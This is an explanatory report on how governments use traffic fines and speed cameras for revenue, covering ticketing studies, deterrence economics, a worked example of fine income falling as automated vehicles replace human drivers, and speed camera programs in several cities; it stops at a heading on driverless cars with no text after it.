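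Massachusetts towns keep half of the money from speeding fines. They can't raise property taxes above a legal limit unless voters approve an "override". In towns where voters had rejected one, local police were 28 percentage points more likely to fine a driver they had stopped, after allowing for the driver's speed and other characteristics. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, and the published version puts it at 26 points. State troopers didn't fine drivers more often in these towns. If drivers there were more dangerous, troopers should have been stricter too.

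Troopers may patrol different roads from local police, so the two groups may stop different kinds of driver. Two months of data also can't rule out that towns that vote against taxes differ in some other way. The Indiana findings help with this problem, since a local slump should produce more violations whether or not a city has its own court.

Enforcement can also change with the election calendar, even when driving doesn't. Su and Buerger (2025), in *Playing politics with traffic fines*, found that California counties collected 9 percent less in traffic fines per resident in years when the sheriff was up for election, and the drop was larger when the race was competitive. Drivers have no obvious reason to behave better in those years. Sheriffs seem to ease off when tickets might lose them votes, which would make enforcement partly a political choice.

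### Do the extra tickets prevent crashes?

A ticket can slow a driver down even if the officer wrote it to raise money. The benefit is hard to measure because dangerous towns tend to have more tickets and more crashes, which makes tickets look ineffective. To avoid this problem, Makowsky and Stratmann (2009), in *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, studied changes in ticketing that followed from a town's budget problems, which presumably have little to do with how people drive.

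A study of over 300 Massachusetts towns, covering 21 months between 2001 and 2003, estimated that 100 extra tickets led to 14.3 fewer crashes and 6 fewer injuries. The effect on deaths was unclear. An average town had 37 crashes and wrote 82 tickets a month, so writing 100 more in a month would more than double its ticketing.

This estimate is right only if budget problems affect crashes only through tickets. A town short of money might also neglect its roads, which would make tickets look less effective than they are, though Makowsky and Stratmann controlled for road spending. The link between budget problems and tickets was also less consistent than they had expected. Towns wrote more tickets when officials had asked voters for larger tax increases, whether or not the voters agreed. But when voters approved a request for less than about $750,000, the number of tickets fell.

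Another Massachusetts study, by Dara Lee Luca, supports the result. Carpenter and colleagues report that Luca looked at tickets in November and December 2002 and found that 1 percent more tickets led to 0.28 percent fewer crashes. For a town with the average numbers above, that is about 13 fewer crashes per 100 extra tickets. The two studies aren't fully independent, since they cover the same state and overlapping months.

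A revenue motive therefore doesn't make a ticket useless. A town that writes more speeding tickets because it is short of money may make its roads safer, and it may see more crashes if it later loses that incentive. The benefit depends on the offense. Ferguson also fined people for tall grass and for the way they walked in the road, which probably did little for road safety. Traffic enforcement can also take officers away from other work, and cities that rely more on fines solve a smaller share of their crimes on average, according to the Reason Foundation.

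### Who gets the extra tickets?

In the Massachusetts data from 2001, police fined 30 percent of the local drivers they stopped for speeding and 51 percent of those from out of town. They fined 66 percent of out-of-state drivers, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Political Economy at Any Speed*, a summary of the published study. These gaps shrink after adjusting for speed and other differences, but local police were still 10 percentage points more likely to fine a driver from another Massachusetts town than a local one, and 20 points more likely to fine a driver from another state.

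Makowsky and Stratmann suggest that officers also consider how likely a driver is to contest the ticket, because a full appeal requires the officer to appear in court. Drivers who live far away are less likely to make the trip. Outsiders' lack of a local vote can't be the only factor, since neither a driver from the next town nor one from another state can vote locally. State troopers, who have no stake in town elections, also fined out-of-state drivers more often.

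In their later study, Makowsky and Stratmann found that when towns were short of money, local police fined out-of-town drivers they would previously have let off with a warning. They found no evidence that police stopped more of these drivers.

The evidence on tourists is mixed. In California, traffic fines per resident were higher in counties that got more of their revenue from hotel taxes, which suggests that visitors paid some of them. In Massachusetts, police were less likely to fine drivers in towns with more tourism jobs, perhaps because a reputation for tickets would be bad for business.

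In Ferguson, Black people made up 67 percent of the population but received 90 percent of the citations from 2012 to 2014. Officers gave a Black person four or more citations at once 73 times, but did so only twice with anyone else. The racial gap in speeding charges was 48 percent larger when officers relied on something other than radar or laser, such as their own visual estimate. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that differences in how often people broke the law couldn't explain the gaps, and that intentional discrimination was part of the cause.

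In Indiana, by contrast, when cities with a court lost tax revenue, police wrote more tickets to white drivers, while the number for Black drivers didn't change. Ticketed drivers also had higher incomes and were more likely to pay, and an officer who wants to bring in money has good reason to ticket people who can afford it.

These findings are compatible because the Ferguson figures cover all of the city's enforcement, while Mughan and Singla looked at the tickets that police added when revenue fell. Black drivers in Indiana could still receive more than their share of tickets overall. Ferguson's court could also make money from people who couldn't pay, because it added charges whenever they missed a payment or a court date.

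Studies disagree on whether fines fall more heavily on minority and poor communities overall. In California, Su found that traffic fines per resident were higher in counties with Hispanic majorities and rose by 16 to 17 cents with each additional percentage point of poverty. In the study of 93 California cities that found no link to budgets, fine revenue rose with the minority share of the population, and more steeply where white officers were overrepresented in the police. The national recession study found no significant relationship with either race or income. Mughan and Singla warn that ending revenue-motivated ticketing might not reduce racial disparities, because in Indiana the extra tickets to white drivers had been narrowing the gap.

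## How does fine revenue change as fewer people break the rules?

If extra tickets prevent crashes, as the Massachusetts studies suggest, they do so by persuading some drivers to stop speeding, and those drivers then stop paying fines. A government that depends on fines therefore needs enforcement strict enough to bring in money but not so strict that the offences disappear. Most of the economic theory of fines is about governments that care only about harm, which do not face this problem.

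### Fines meant to prevent harm

The modern theory comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), which treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. In this theory, the government tries to minimise society's total loss, which is the harm from offences, minus offenders' gains, plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders.

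A prisoner loses income and freedom, and other people pay for the guards and buildings. A fine transfers money from the offender to the public, so Becker puts its social cost at about zero, apart from the expense of collecting it. The best fine would equal the harm done by one more offence plus the cost of catching the offender.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that, because police usually catch only some offenders, a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. If illegal parking does $10 of harm and wardens catch one offence in 20, the best fine is $200. The expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government catches the driver and collects the money, is then $10, the same as the harm. If each fine also costs $15 to process, the best fine rises to $215.

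Doubling a $200 fine to $400 and halving the chance of detection would deter drivers just as well and cost less to enforce. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to very few patrols and a fine equal to everything the offender owns. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to stop short of that. People who dislike risk suffer more from a small chance of ruin than from a larger chance of a modest fine. The same patrol may also look for several offences, so a city that cut patrols to save money on minor offences would also catch fewer dangerous drivers.

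Because enforcement is expensive, it makes sense to set the expected fine a little below the harm and leave some harmful offences undeterred. For some offences the gap is much wider. Polinsky and Shavell cite an American estimate that put the expected fine for drunk driving at $12.82 and the expected harm at $47.77, both in 1986 dollars.

Fine revenue matters in this theory mainly because it reduces everyone else's taxes. If all drivers started obeying the rules, taxes would have to cover the whole cost of enforcement, but a government that wanted to prevent harm would still consider this a success.

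The theory also assumes that nobody wastes effort on getting hold of the money. *Law Enforcement with Rent Dissipation* (Mungan and Dillbary, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, officials compete for a share of the fines and use up resources that society could have put to other uses. The best fine is then lower than in the standard theory if offences fall only a little when fines rise, and higher if they fall a lot. This is probably because a higher fine gives officials more money to compete for in the first case and less in the second.

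### A government that wants the money

For a government that wants revenue, the sum to maximise is:

**Net revenue = human drivers × violations per driver × expected fine − enforcement cost**

A higher expected fine brings in more from each violation but reduces the number of violations. In a hypothetical town with 100,000 drivers, each driver commits 10 − 0.5*s* violations a year, where *s* is the expected fine in dollars. An expected fine of $5 could mean a $100 fine and a one-in-20 chance of having to pay it. Each driver then commits 7.5 violations and pays an average of $37.50 a year, so the town collects $3.75 million.

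At an expected fine of $10, each driver commits 5 violations and revenue peaks at $5 million. At $15, revenue is back down to $3.75 million, and at $20 nobody offends and the town collects nothing. Revenue peaks where a 1 percent increase in the expected fine reduces violations by 1 percent. Economists call the ratio of these two percentages an elasticity. At $5 the elasticity is only about a third, so the town can still collect more money by raising its fines.

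A town at the peak has no financial reason to prevent the 500,000 violations that remain. *Optimal Law Enforcement with a Rent-Seeking Government* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2002) compares a government that mainly wants revenue with one that wants to maximise social welfare. The revenue-seeking government is harsher on minor offences such as illegal parking, as long as offenders can afford the fines, and laxer on major crimes.

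In the imaginary town, a revenue-seeking government may set fines higher or lower than a welfare-minded one, depending on how much harm each violation does. If enforcement is free and each violation does $5 of harm, the welfare-minded government sets the expected fine at $5, while the revenue-seeking one sets it at $10. If each violation does $15 of harm, the welfare-minded government raises the expected fine to $15, but the revenue-seeking one keeps it at $10. Drivers then commit 500,000 violations a year, compared with 250,000 under the $15 fine.

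An agency that earns money from each offender it catches also has a reason to limit its patrols, because deterrence leaves it with fewer people to catch. Garoupa and Klerman (2010), in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, call this the "strategic effect". Their model assumes the same kind of straight-line response as the example above. If detection costs nothing, a single agency stops increasing its effort when half of the potential offenders are still offending. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* also models enforcers who earn money from each detection, and it supports the argument that they might never monitor people intensively.

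Competition weakens an agency's incentive to hold back enforcement to protect its fine income. In Garoupa and Klerman's model, when only one agency has the evidence for each offence, many competing agencies together make twice as much effort as a single agency would for the same reward, because each ignores the income the others lose when it deters offences. A village beside an interstate may be in a similar position. Many of the drivers it tickets won't return soon and don't know how strict its police are, so heavy enforcement probably costs it little future revenue.

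The number of tickets is an unreliable measure of police effort because drivers respond to enforcement. *Policing For Profit*, a study of towns in Saskatchewan, Canada, models what happens when towns keep more of their fine revenue. Officers may work harder and drivers may behave more safely, but the number of tickets could rise or fall because police catch a larger share of fewer offences.

### When machines replace some of the drivers

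Suppose machines that never break a rule replace 20 percent of the drivers in the imaginary town. With an expected fine of $5, revenue falls from $3.75 million to $3 million. The town can recover the loss by raising the expected fine to $7.50, for example by increasing a $100 fine to $150. The remaining human drivers then commit 6.25 violations a year instead of 7.5, but each pays an average of $46.88 instead of $37.50, or 25 percent more.

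The table shows what the town collects as machines replace more of its drivers. The last column subtracts enforcement costs, which stay at $1 million a year however many tickets the town writes.

| Drivers replaced | Revenue at $5 | Revenue at $7.50 | Revenue at $10 (the peak) | Peak revenue after fixed costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3.75 million | $4.69 million | $5.00 million | $4.00 million |
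| 20% | $3.00 million | $3.75 million | $4.00 million | $3.00 million |
| 40% | $2.25 million | $2.81 million | $3.00 million | $2.00 million |
| 60% | $1.50 million | $1.88 million | $2.00 million | $1.00 million |
| 80% | $0.75 million | $0.94 million | $1.00 million | $0 |

Revenue still peaks at an expected fine of $10, because losing a fifth of the drivers reduces revenue by a fifth whatever the fine. A town that already has an expected fine of $10 therefore can't recover the lost revenue by raising it. When machines replace 20 percent of the town's drivers, its revenue falls from $5 million to $4 million, and raising the expected fine to $12 would reduce revenue further, to $3.84 million.

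A town that starts with a $5 fine can make up its losses by raising the fine only until machines have replaced 25 percent of its drivers. At that point, the most it can collect is the original $3.75 million. At 40 percent, the most it can collect is $3 million. Towns that have already raised their fines the most have the least room to raise them further, so they may look for new offences or charges instead.

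Fixed costs make the percentage loss larger. At an expected fine of $5, the town starts with $2.75 million after costs and has $2 million left when machines replace 20 percent of its drivers, a loss of 27 percent. The town breaks even when machines have replaced about 73 percent of drivers, or 80 percent if it sets the best possible fine. Beyond these points enforcement costs more than it brings in, and a town would continue only if it valued the safety benefits.

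### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that the drivers who switch to automated vehicles are typical. If the 20 percent who switched had committed 40 percent of the violations, revenue at an expected fine of $5 would fall to $2.25 million instead of $3 million. If they had been unusually careful drivers, revenue would hardly change. Automated vehicles could also reduce speeding among the remaining human drivers, since it is hard to speed behind a car that keeps to the limit.

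Technology that makes human drivers more careful would have a different effect from technology that replaces them. Suppose that warning software in every car prevented two violations per driver a year, so that each driver committed 8 − 0.5*s*. Revenue at an expected fine of $5 would fall to $2.75 million, and the expected fine that maximizes revenue would fall from $10 to $8. A town charging an expected $10 could then collect more by lowering its fines.

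Fines can also become too high to collect. Suppose police catch one violation in 16 and four out of five of the drivers they catch pay, which gives the example's one-in-20 chance of paying a fine. After machines replace 20 percent of the town's drivers, it raises the fine from $100 to $150, but now only three out of five pay. The expected fine per violation rises to about $5.63, and the town collects $3.23 million. If four out of five had still paid, those figures would have been $7.50 and $3.75 million. An unpaid fine can still deter violations if drivers lose their licence for not paying, but it brings in no money.

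Patrols may find fewer offenders per hour as the number of human drivers falls. An Indiana city with its own court takes in $31.50 a ticket, so an officer who costs $63 an hour has to write two tickets an hour to cover that cost. On a road where far more people speed than police can stop, the officer could keep up that pace for some time. Revenue there might hold steady at first and then fall quickly once offenders became hard to find.

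Even a government concerned with public welfare would have reason to cut patrols. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the government spends on enforcement until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of net harm. With fewer human drivers to deter, it reaches that point at a lower level of spending.

Many local governments can't set their own fines. Where state law caps the fine, as in Indiana, a city that has reached the cap can raise the expected fine only by catching more drivers.

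For some offences, such as parking without a permit, lawful payments would replace part of the lost fine revenue, but drivers who stop speeding have no comparable payment to make. Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024), in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, used Stanford University's campus to test methods for placing a limited number of parking patrols. They estimated that better-placed patrols would raise parking permit earnings by more than $300,000 a year, or 2 percent.

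### How drivers respond to higher fines

The straight-line response in the example is invented. Whether a government can raise more money by raising its fines depends on how real drivers respond. Queensland, Australia, sharply increased its speeding fines on 1 July 2022. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) compared people who were speeding in the 150 days before that date with those who were speeding in the 150 days after.

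For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the fine rose from A$183 to A$431 and the penalty points from one to three. A driver who collects 12 points within three years can lose their licence. For the other speeds studied, the fine rose by 41 to 68 percent but the points stayed the same.

The main sample was 149,755 offences recorded by fixed cameras, including 27,077 at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit. Gauriot and Wisniewska checked whether each driver committed another speeding offence within a year, ignoring the first 14 days because drivers might not yet have received the notice. Before the reform, 34.8 percent of drivers in the 11–12 km/h group reoffended. The reform reduced this by 4.6 percentage points, or 13 percent.

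Where only the fine rose, the estimated drop in reoffending was 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a drop of about 2 points, so higher fines alone may have had a small effect. Some groups of drivers did reoffend less when only the fine rose, including those caught by cameras in higher-income areas.

The drop doesn't seem to be seasonal. Gauriot and Wisniewska repeated the overall comparison for the start of each quarter from 2015 to 2019 and found no significant fall in reoffending. It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from the penalty points, because the 11–12 km/h group also had the largest fine increase, at 136 percent. A further comparison with drivers at 9 or 10 km/h over the limit doesn't separate the two effects either, since their fine rose by only 57 percent. The points are a plausible explanation, but such a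 large fine increase might have had some effect without them.

Even in the 11–12 km/h group, reoffending fell much less than the fine rose. If the number of repeat offences fell by 13 percent while each fine rose by 136 percent, the state would charge these drivers about twice as much in total for reoffending as before. The implied elasticity is about 0.1, far below 1, the level at which revenue peaks. This estimate is rough because the study records whether drivers reoffended, not how often, and covers only drivers a camera had already caught.

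The number of fines is consistent with this, at least for fixed cameras, which issued about as many fines per day just after the reform as just before it. Signs warn drivers about these cameras, so the drivers they catch may be unusually hard to deter. Mobile cameras issued fewer fines after the reform. Drivers may have slowed down or used traffic apps to avoid the cameras, or the state may have changed when and where it used them.

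Queensland therefore looks more like the imaginary town at $5 than the one at $10. A government in that position could probably recover some of the revenue lost from fewer offences by raising fines, which the people who still drive themselves would pay. Penalty points would help it less, since they bring in no money and seem to prevent later offences that would have led to fines.

Some drivers avoided the points without reducing the state's revenue. In Queensland, a car's registered owner can name someone else as the driver, and that person then receives the fine and the points. Mobile cameras often photograph cars from behind, which makes a false name harder to detect. In the 11–12 km/h group, the share of mobile-camera fines that owners transferred to someone else rose by 30 to 60 percent, from a base of less than 2 percent. The immediate jump at the reform date was not statistically significant,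 but the share kept rising afterwards.

A higher fine can deter only people who know about it. A year after the reform, two-thirds of Queensland drivers surveyed couldn't identify the new lowest speeding bracket.

Gauriot and Wisniewska summarise mixed evidence from elsewhere. In Finland, an extra €200 on a speeding fine reduced reoffending by 15 percent over the next six months, but the effect had disappeared after a year. In Florida, an extra $125 reduced the chance of another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points. A Norwegian study found that higher fixed penalties had no effect on speeding in general.

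In the Czech Republic, receiving a ticket reduced reoffending by 70 percent, while a larger fine had only a small and uncertain additional effect. Becker reported that judges commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. Drivers in the imaginary town respond equally to both. If real drivers respond more to the chance of a ticket, a government will reach its revenue peak sooner by catching more offenders than by raising fines. Speed cameras greatly increase the chance of a ticket.

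## What happened to revenue when cameras replaced police officers?

A police officer can stop only one speeding driver at a time, while a camera can record every one that passes. A driver who passes a working camera well over the limit is almost certain to get a ticket. From January to September 2025, New York City's cameras issued nearly 65 speeding tickets for every one that police wrote, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Data Analysis* (2026). In 2014, the programme's first year, cameras issued about 445,000 tickets and police about 118,000, a ratio of less than four to one, according to Insurance Journal's *Speed Camera Tickets Bring Nearly $17M in Revenue for NYC* (2015).

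In New York, Philadelphia and Toronto, the average camera issued fewer tickets over time, but total revenue often rose because governments kept adding cameras.

### From photograph to payment

The New York City Department of Transportation's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024) describes how the city issues speed camera fines. Radar or laser equipment measures a vehicle's speed, and the system photographs any vehicle going more than 10 mph over the limit. A technician checks the images and rejects unclear ones. The city then sends a notice to the vehicle's registered owner, since the camera doesn't photograph the driver. The fine is $50 regardless of speed, plus $25 if the owner doesn't pay within 30 days. Owners can contest a notice before an administrative law judge, and in 2023 they contested about 3 percent of notices.

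A speeding ticket from a New York police officer costs far more than a camera ticket. A first offence carries a fine of $90 to $600, an $88 state surcharge and 4 to 11 points on the driver's licence. A camera ticket carries a lower fine and no points, but cameras make up for the lower fine by issuing more tickets.

In Philadelphia, a police officer reviews each photograph before the ticket goes out, according to the City of Philadelphia's *New PPA report highlights how speed cameras make Philadelphia's streets safer* (2026). If the owner doesn't pay, the debt goes to a collection agency, and a vehicle with three unpaid tickets can be clamped.

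Both cities have hired Verra Mobility to supply and maintain their cameras. Some governments pay their vendor a percentage of ticket revenue, which gives it a reason to produce more tickets. New York doesn't, and Pennsylvania law prohibits payment based on the number of tickets, according to the Pennsylvania State Transportation Advisory Committee's *Evaluation of the Automated Speed Enforcement Pilot on Roosevelt Boulevard* (2022). Other payment arrangements also need oversight. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* found that the city had overpaid Verra by $107,483 for cameras that were relocated, inactive or offline.

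New York's programme took in $1.06 billion from fiscal 2014 to 2023 and cost $659 million to build and run, so the city kept 38 cents of each dollar. Philadelphia's cameras on Roosevelt Boulevard brought in $17.8 million in the first ten months of fiscal 2023, according to Wech (2024), in *Roosevelt Boulevard Automated Speed Camera Annual Report*. The expenses listed there add up to $3.7 million, though the report's total line just repeats the last item, $110,008. Based on the $3.7 million sum, the programme kept about 79 cents of each dollar.

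### Fewer tickets per camera, more cameras

The table compares an early and a later period in three cities. The Philadelphia figures cover Roosevelt Boulevard from August to March, excluding the months when the cameras there issued only warnings. They count locations, which can each have several cameras.

| City and periods | Cameras or locations | Tickets | Tickets per camera or location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
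| New York, 2014 and 2023 | 49 → 2,277 | 445,000 → 5.92 million | 9,082 → 2,599 (down 71%) |
| Philadelphia, 2020–21 and 2023–24 | 8 → 10 | 305,744 → 136,825 | 38,218 → 13,683 (down 64%) |
| Toronto, 2024 and 2025 | 75 → 150 | 481,342 → 674,112 | 6,418 → 4,494 (down 30%) |

NYC DOT reports a larger drop for New York, 94 percent, because it counts tickets per camera per day. The 2014 cameras probably weren't all in use all year, which makes their annual total look low. Since the fine stayed at $50, drivers were responding to the greater chance of a ticket, not a larger penalty. The average camera still brought in about $136,000 in 2023, compared with roughly $347,000 in 2014.

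New cameras can hide a decline in tickets at older ones, as they did in Philadelphia. In August 2022, Roosevelt Boulevard's cameras issued 39,767 tickets, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Two locations that had opened that summer produced two-thirds of those tickets, while tickets at the eight original locations had fallen by 39 percent. In March 2024, all ten locations together issued slightly fewer tickets than the original eight had in March 2022.

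The city then expanded again to Broad Street, where cameras began issuing fines in November 2025 and had produced 335,294 tickets by the end of March, according to the Philadelphia Parking Authority's *2026 Speed Camera Enforcement Program State Report* (2026). Roosevelt Boulevard's cameras issued fewer in all of fiscal 2024. On Broad Street too, monthly violations had already fallen 67 percent from their peak, which came during the warning period.

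The figures in the City of Toronto's *Administrative Penalty System* (2026) exaggerate the decline per camera. The province shut the cameras down in mid-November 2025, and the shorter year accounts for more than a third of the drop. Some of the new cameras may also have gone to streets with fewer speeders.

In New York, total speed-camera tickets have started to fall as well. The city issued 4.88 million in fiscal 2025, according to the New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025), nearly 18 percent fewer than in calendar 2023. The number fell even though the city had more cameras, over 2,400 by January 2025 (NYC DOT, 2025). Yet parking and camera tickets combined rose 2.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Tickets from bus-mounted cameras, which catch drivers who block bus lanes and stops, increased more than sixfold to about 1.3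 million, and the combined total would have fallen without that increase.

Evasion explains little of the decline in New York's camera tickets. In 2023 New York rejected 45 percent of its camera records, up from about 10 percent at the start, and blamed 65 percent of the rejections on covered, fake or missing licence plates. Those plates accounted for more than 3 million rejected records a year, worth up to about $150 million in fines. If every one of those records had become a ticket, daily tickets per camera would have fallen by about 91 percent since 2014 instead of 94 percent. Evasion is much rarer in Philadelphia, where such plates accounted for 2.6 percent of the violations captured on camera in fiscal 2026.

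The remaining revenue comes disproportionately from repeat offenders. Of the vehicles that got a New York camera ticket in 2023, 74 percent got one or two. The other 26 percent got about 61 percent of the tickets. Vehicles with ten or more tickets made up 3 percent of ticketed vehicles but got 19 percent of the tickets.

### Budgets that counted on the money

Washington, DC, expected $93.7 million from its traffic cameras in fiscal 2014. With one month of the year left, it had collected $26.1 million, 62 percent less than at the same point in 2013, according to UrbanTurf's *DC Is Stopping*. The headline attributes the drop to better driving, though such a sudden drop may also have had other causes.

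A decade later the city was collecting far more. Fox Business' *Department of Transportation proposes scrapping automated traffic cameras in DC* gives official revenue figures of $139.5 million for fiscal 2023, $213.3 million for 2024 and $267.3 million for 2025. Much of the growth probably came from new cameras. The DC Fiscal Policy Institute, a local think tank, reported a plan to add 342 cameras to the existing 145, and The Washington Informer later counted nearly 550 in operation. The dates of these counts don't match the fiscal years exactly, but revenue nearly doubled while the number of cameras almost quadrupled, so the average camera brought in roughly half as much.

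When the US Department of Transportation proposed banning Washington's cameras, Mayor Muriel Bowser said that removing them would leave a "$1 billion hole" in the budget over four years, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. That total is almost exactly four times the cameras' 2025 revenue, so if drivers slow down, the city could reach it only by adding cameras or raising fines.

Chicago's speed cameras raised $78.2 million in 2021, according to the Chicago Council Office of Financial Analysis' *Automated Speed Enforcement (Speed Camera) Revenues* (2022). The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Chicago Speed Cameras Fines Motorists over $102 million on 2023* puts 2023 revenue at about $102 million, more than half of it from tickets with a late fee. Revenue fell by $11.3 million to $90.9 million in 2024, according to Illinois Policy's *Chicago speed cameras take $90.9 million from drivers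 in 2024*, an analysis of city data by an advocacy group that opposes the cameras.

Chicago responded by adding 50 cameras to its existing 165. Illinois Policy reported that the mayor had proposed new cameras to raise $11 million for police department jobs. Revenue had fallen by slightly more than that in 2024. In July 2025, after the first 22 had gone up, the city's speed cameras produced more tickets than in any month since May 2022, according to Illinois Policy's *Chicago speed cameras hit 3-year ticket high in July*. Tickets over the 12 months to July were still down 1 percent.

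Alexandria, Virginia, raised $2.3 million from its cameras in fiscal 2024 but budgeted only $2.0 million for 2026, partly because it expected drivers to change their behaviour, according to the City of Alexandria's *Budget Questions & Answers* (2025).

### London's shrinking charge

Revenue from London's Ultra Low Emission Zone is meant to fall as people switch to cleaner vehicles. Owners of older, more polluting petrol and diesel vehicles pay £12.50 for each day they drive in the zone. Like a congestion charge, this is a user charge, not a fine. The Greater London Authority (2025) describes a successful zone as "one that generates ever smaller income".

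After London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) first expanded beyond central London in 2021, drivers switched to cleaner vehicles faster than expected. Transport for London, which runs the zone, cut its income forecasts by £300 million for 2022/23, £200 million for 2023/24 and £100 million for 2024/25, according to City AM's *Lower than forecast ULEZ receipts hit transport network's coffers*. The zone grew to cover all of London in 2023. Transport for London's *London-wide ULEZ One Year Report* notes that many drivers had already changed vehicles by then. Their switch therefore never appeared as a drop in income from the larger zone.

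Income hasn't clearly fallen since. A press report reposted by longform.social puts it at £215 million in 2024 and £219 million in 2025. What Car?'s *Drivers fleeced for £250 million in low-emission zone fees* puts the cost of running the zone at £100 million in 2025, which would leave well over £100 million. The Greater London Authority still expects the 2023 expansion to produce no net revenue within a few years. Penalties could keep income up for a while even as fewer vehicles owe the daily charge. Transport for London attributes 94 percent of the outstanding penalty debt to persistent evaders, so collecting any of that debt would add to revenue.

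### Ontario turns its cameras off

Drivers who slow down for a speed camera can speed up again once it is gone, whereas a driver who has replaced an old diesel van stays compliant. Ontario, Canada, tested this when it banned municipal speed cameras from 14 November 2025. More than 40 municipalities had installed over 700 of them since 2019, according to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*. Premier Doug Ford called the cameras a "cash grab", and his government argued that they didn't stop speeding when it happened, because tickets reached drivers weeks later.

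The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compares speeds at 104 former camera sites before and after the ban. The share of vehicles going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0 to 8.1 percent. The speed that 85 percent of vehicles stay at or below rose by 4.8 km/h. The "after" figures come from three-day studies rather than the cameras, but city staff compared the two methods and found a difference of less than 1 km/h. The cameras had evidently been slowing drivers down, despite the delay in sending tickets.

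Toronto had been using its speed camera revenue to pay for school crossing guards (C$31.2 million) and 18 traffic police officers (C$3.9 million). For comparison, vehicle owners paid C$46.7 million in 2025 in camera speeding penalties issued that year under the city's new penalty system. Part of that went to a provincial fund for victims. The mayor said that the city's road safety budget would be at least C$40 million to C$50 million short and that about 100 people who processed tickets would lose their jobs, according to Global News' *Speed camera ban comes into effect*.

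Smaller places lost less. Niagara Now reported that Niagara-on-the-Lake would need about C$140,000 to replace its camera revenue, equal to a 0.8 percent increase in the property tax levy. The town said it did not have to delay or cancel any projects, because property taxes already paid for its safety measures.

Twenty Ontario mayors asked the province to cover severance, lost safety funding and any new policing costs (Patrocinio, 2025, *Ontario municipalities are pushing back against speed cameras ban*). Many cities had signed long contracts with vendors. The province set aside C$210 million for measures such as speed bumps (insauga, 2025, *Ontario to spend $210M on non-speed camera road safety measures following ban*). These measures could slow drivers down, but the funding wouldn't replace the annual income from cameras.

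### Tickets issued by mistake

Errors have made the "cash grab" charge much more believable. Baltimore shut down its speed cameras in 2013 after they issued erroneous tickets, including one to a car that was standing still. A leaked audit later put the cameras' error rate at 10 percent. If that rate applied to all tickets and owners paid the wrong ones as often as the right ones, about a tenth of the revenue came from people who owed nothing.

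In January 2026 the Philadelphia Parking Authority discovered that one Broad Street location had lost its speed limit and camera warning signs, but it kept the cameras there running until 22 April. It dismissed 23,195 violations, 12,214 of which owners had already paid, and had to refund $1.25 million. The number of payments suggests that owners rarely check whether a camera ticket is valid.

For the same reason, successful challenges are a poor measure of accuracy. In 2023, New York's judges found owners not guilty in 18,801 speed-camera cases, which was 0.3 percent of the tickets issued that year and 14 percent of the cases that went to a hearing. The true error rate is probably between these two percentages, since people with a good defence are more likely to ask for a hearing.

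### Do cameras prevent crashes?

Injuries and deaths near the cameras New York City installed in 2022 fell from 1,085 in 2021 to 1,052 in 2023. On stretches of the same roads more than a quarter of a mile from any camera, they rose from 3,068 to 3,415. NYC DOT summarises this as 14 percent fewer injuries and deaths, but 14 is the gap in percentage points between the two changes, and the proportional difference is about 13 percent. The city puts cameras where crashes have been frequent, so some of these places might have improved without them.

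Two academic studies also found that crashes fell as tickets did. One followed more than 1,800 New York cameras from 2019 to 2021 and found 14 percent fewer crashes and 75 percent fewer violations, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior*. The other, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that collisions fell by 30 percent and injuries by 16 percent in the seven months after a camera's arrival, as Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* reported. Its researchers wrote in Vital City that a new camera issues many tickets in its first month, and that the number then drops steeply.

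Philadelphia's results are strong for crashes but less clear for deaths. Crashes on Roosevelt Boulevard fell by 36 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with 6 percent across the city. By 2023 they were less than half the 2019 level in Wech's data, which count crashes differently. However, 11 people died on the Boulevard in 2023, up from 8 in 2019. A University of Pennsylvania study still found a statistically significant reduction in deaths, according to Planetizen's *Philadelphia's Speed Cameras Are Working* (2024). Serious crashes were becoming more common elsewhere in the city, so deaths on the Boulevard might have risen further without cameras. Police also increased their presence on the road and the city made other safety improvements, so the cameras may not account for all of the improvement.

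Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. These numbers are too small to show whether the ban caused more deaths.

Chicago's results are the least favorable to supporters of speed cameras. In March 2021, the city began ticketing drivers going as little as 6 mph over the limit. Camera revenue rose from $77 million in the previous two years to $185.2 million in the next two, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Revenue from Chicago speed cameras more than doubles after 6-10 mph change*. Fatal and serious-injury crashes near the cameras rose from nearly 1,800 to about 1,900. This doesn't show that the extra tickets were useless, because the earlier period included the first year of the pandemic and the comparison didn't include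 roads without cameras. The city told ABC7 Chicago that tickets for going at least 11 mph over the limit had fallen by 15 percent in the first year.

Most of this evidence contradicts the claim that cameras only raise money. Governments may still care about the money, though, and it is seldom possible to tell from their choice of sites whether safety or revenue matters more to them. Pennsylvania returns Philadelphia's net camera revenue to the city as road safety grants, and PennDOT has awarded $85.8 million since 2021. NYC DOT warns that this kind of earmarking can make a city want violations to stay high, and sends its own revenue to the general fund. That removes the incentive for the transportation department, but not for the officials who write the city's budget. The Philadelphia Parking Authority plans to remove cameras from the two school locations with the least activity and install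 new ones at two schools with high crash scores, which makes sense for safety and would probably also produce more tickets.

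## How well do driverless cars obey traffic and parking rules?

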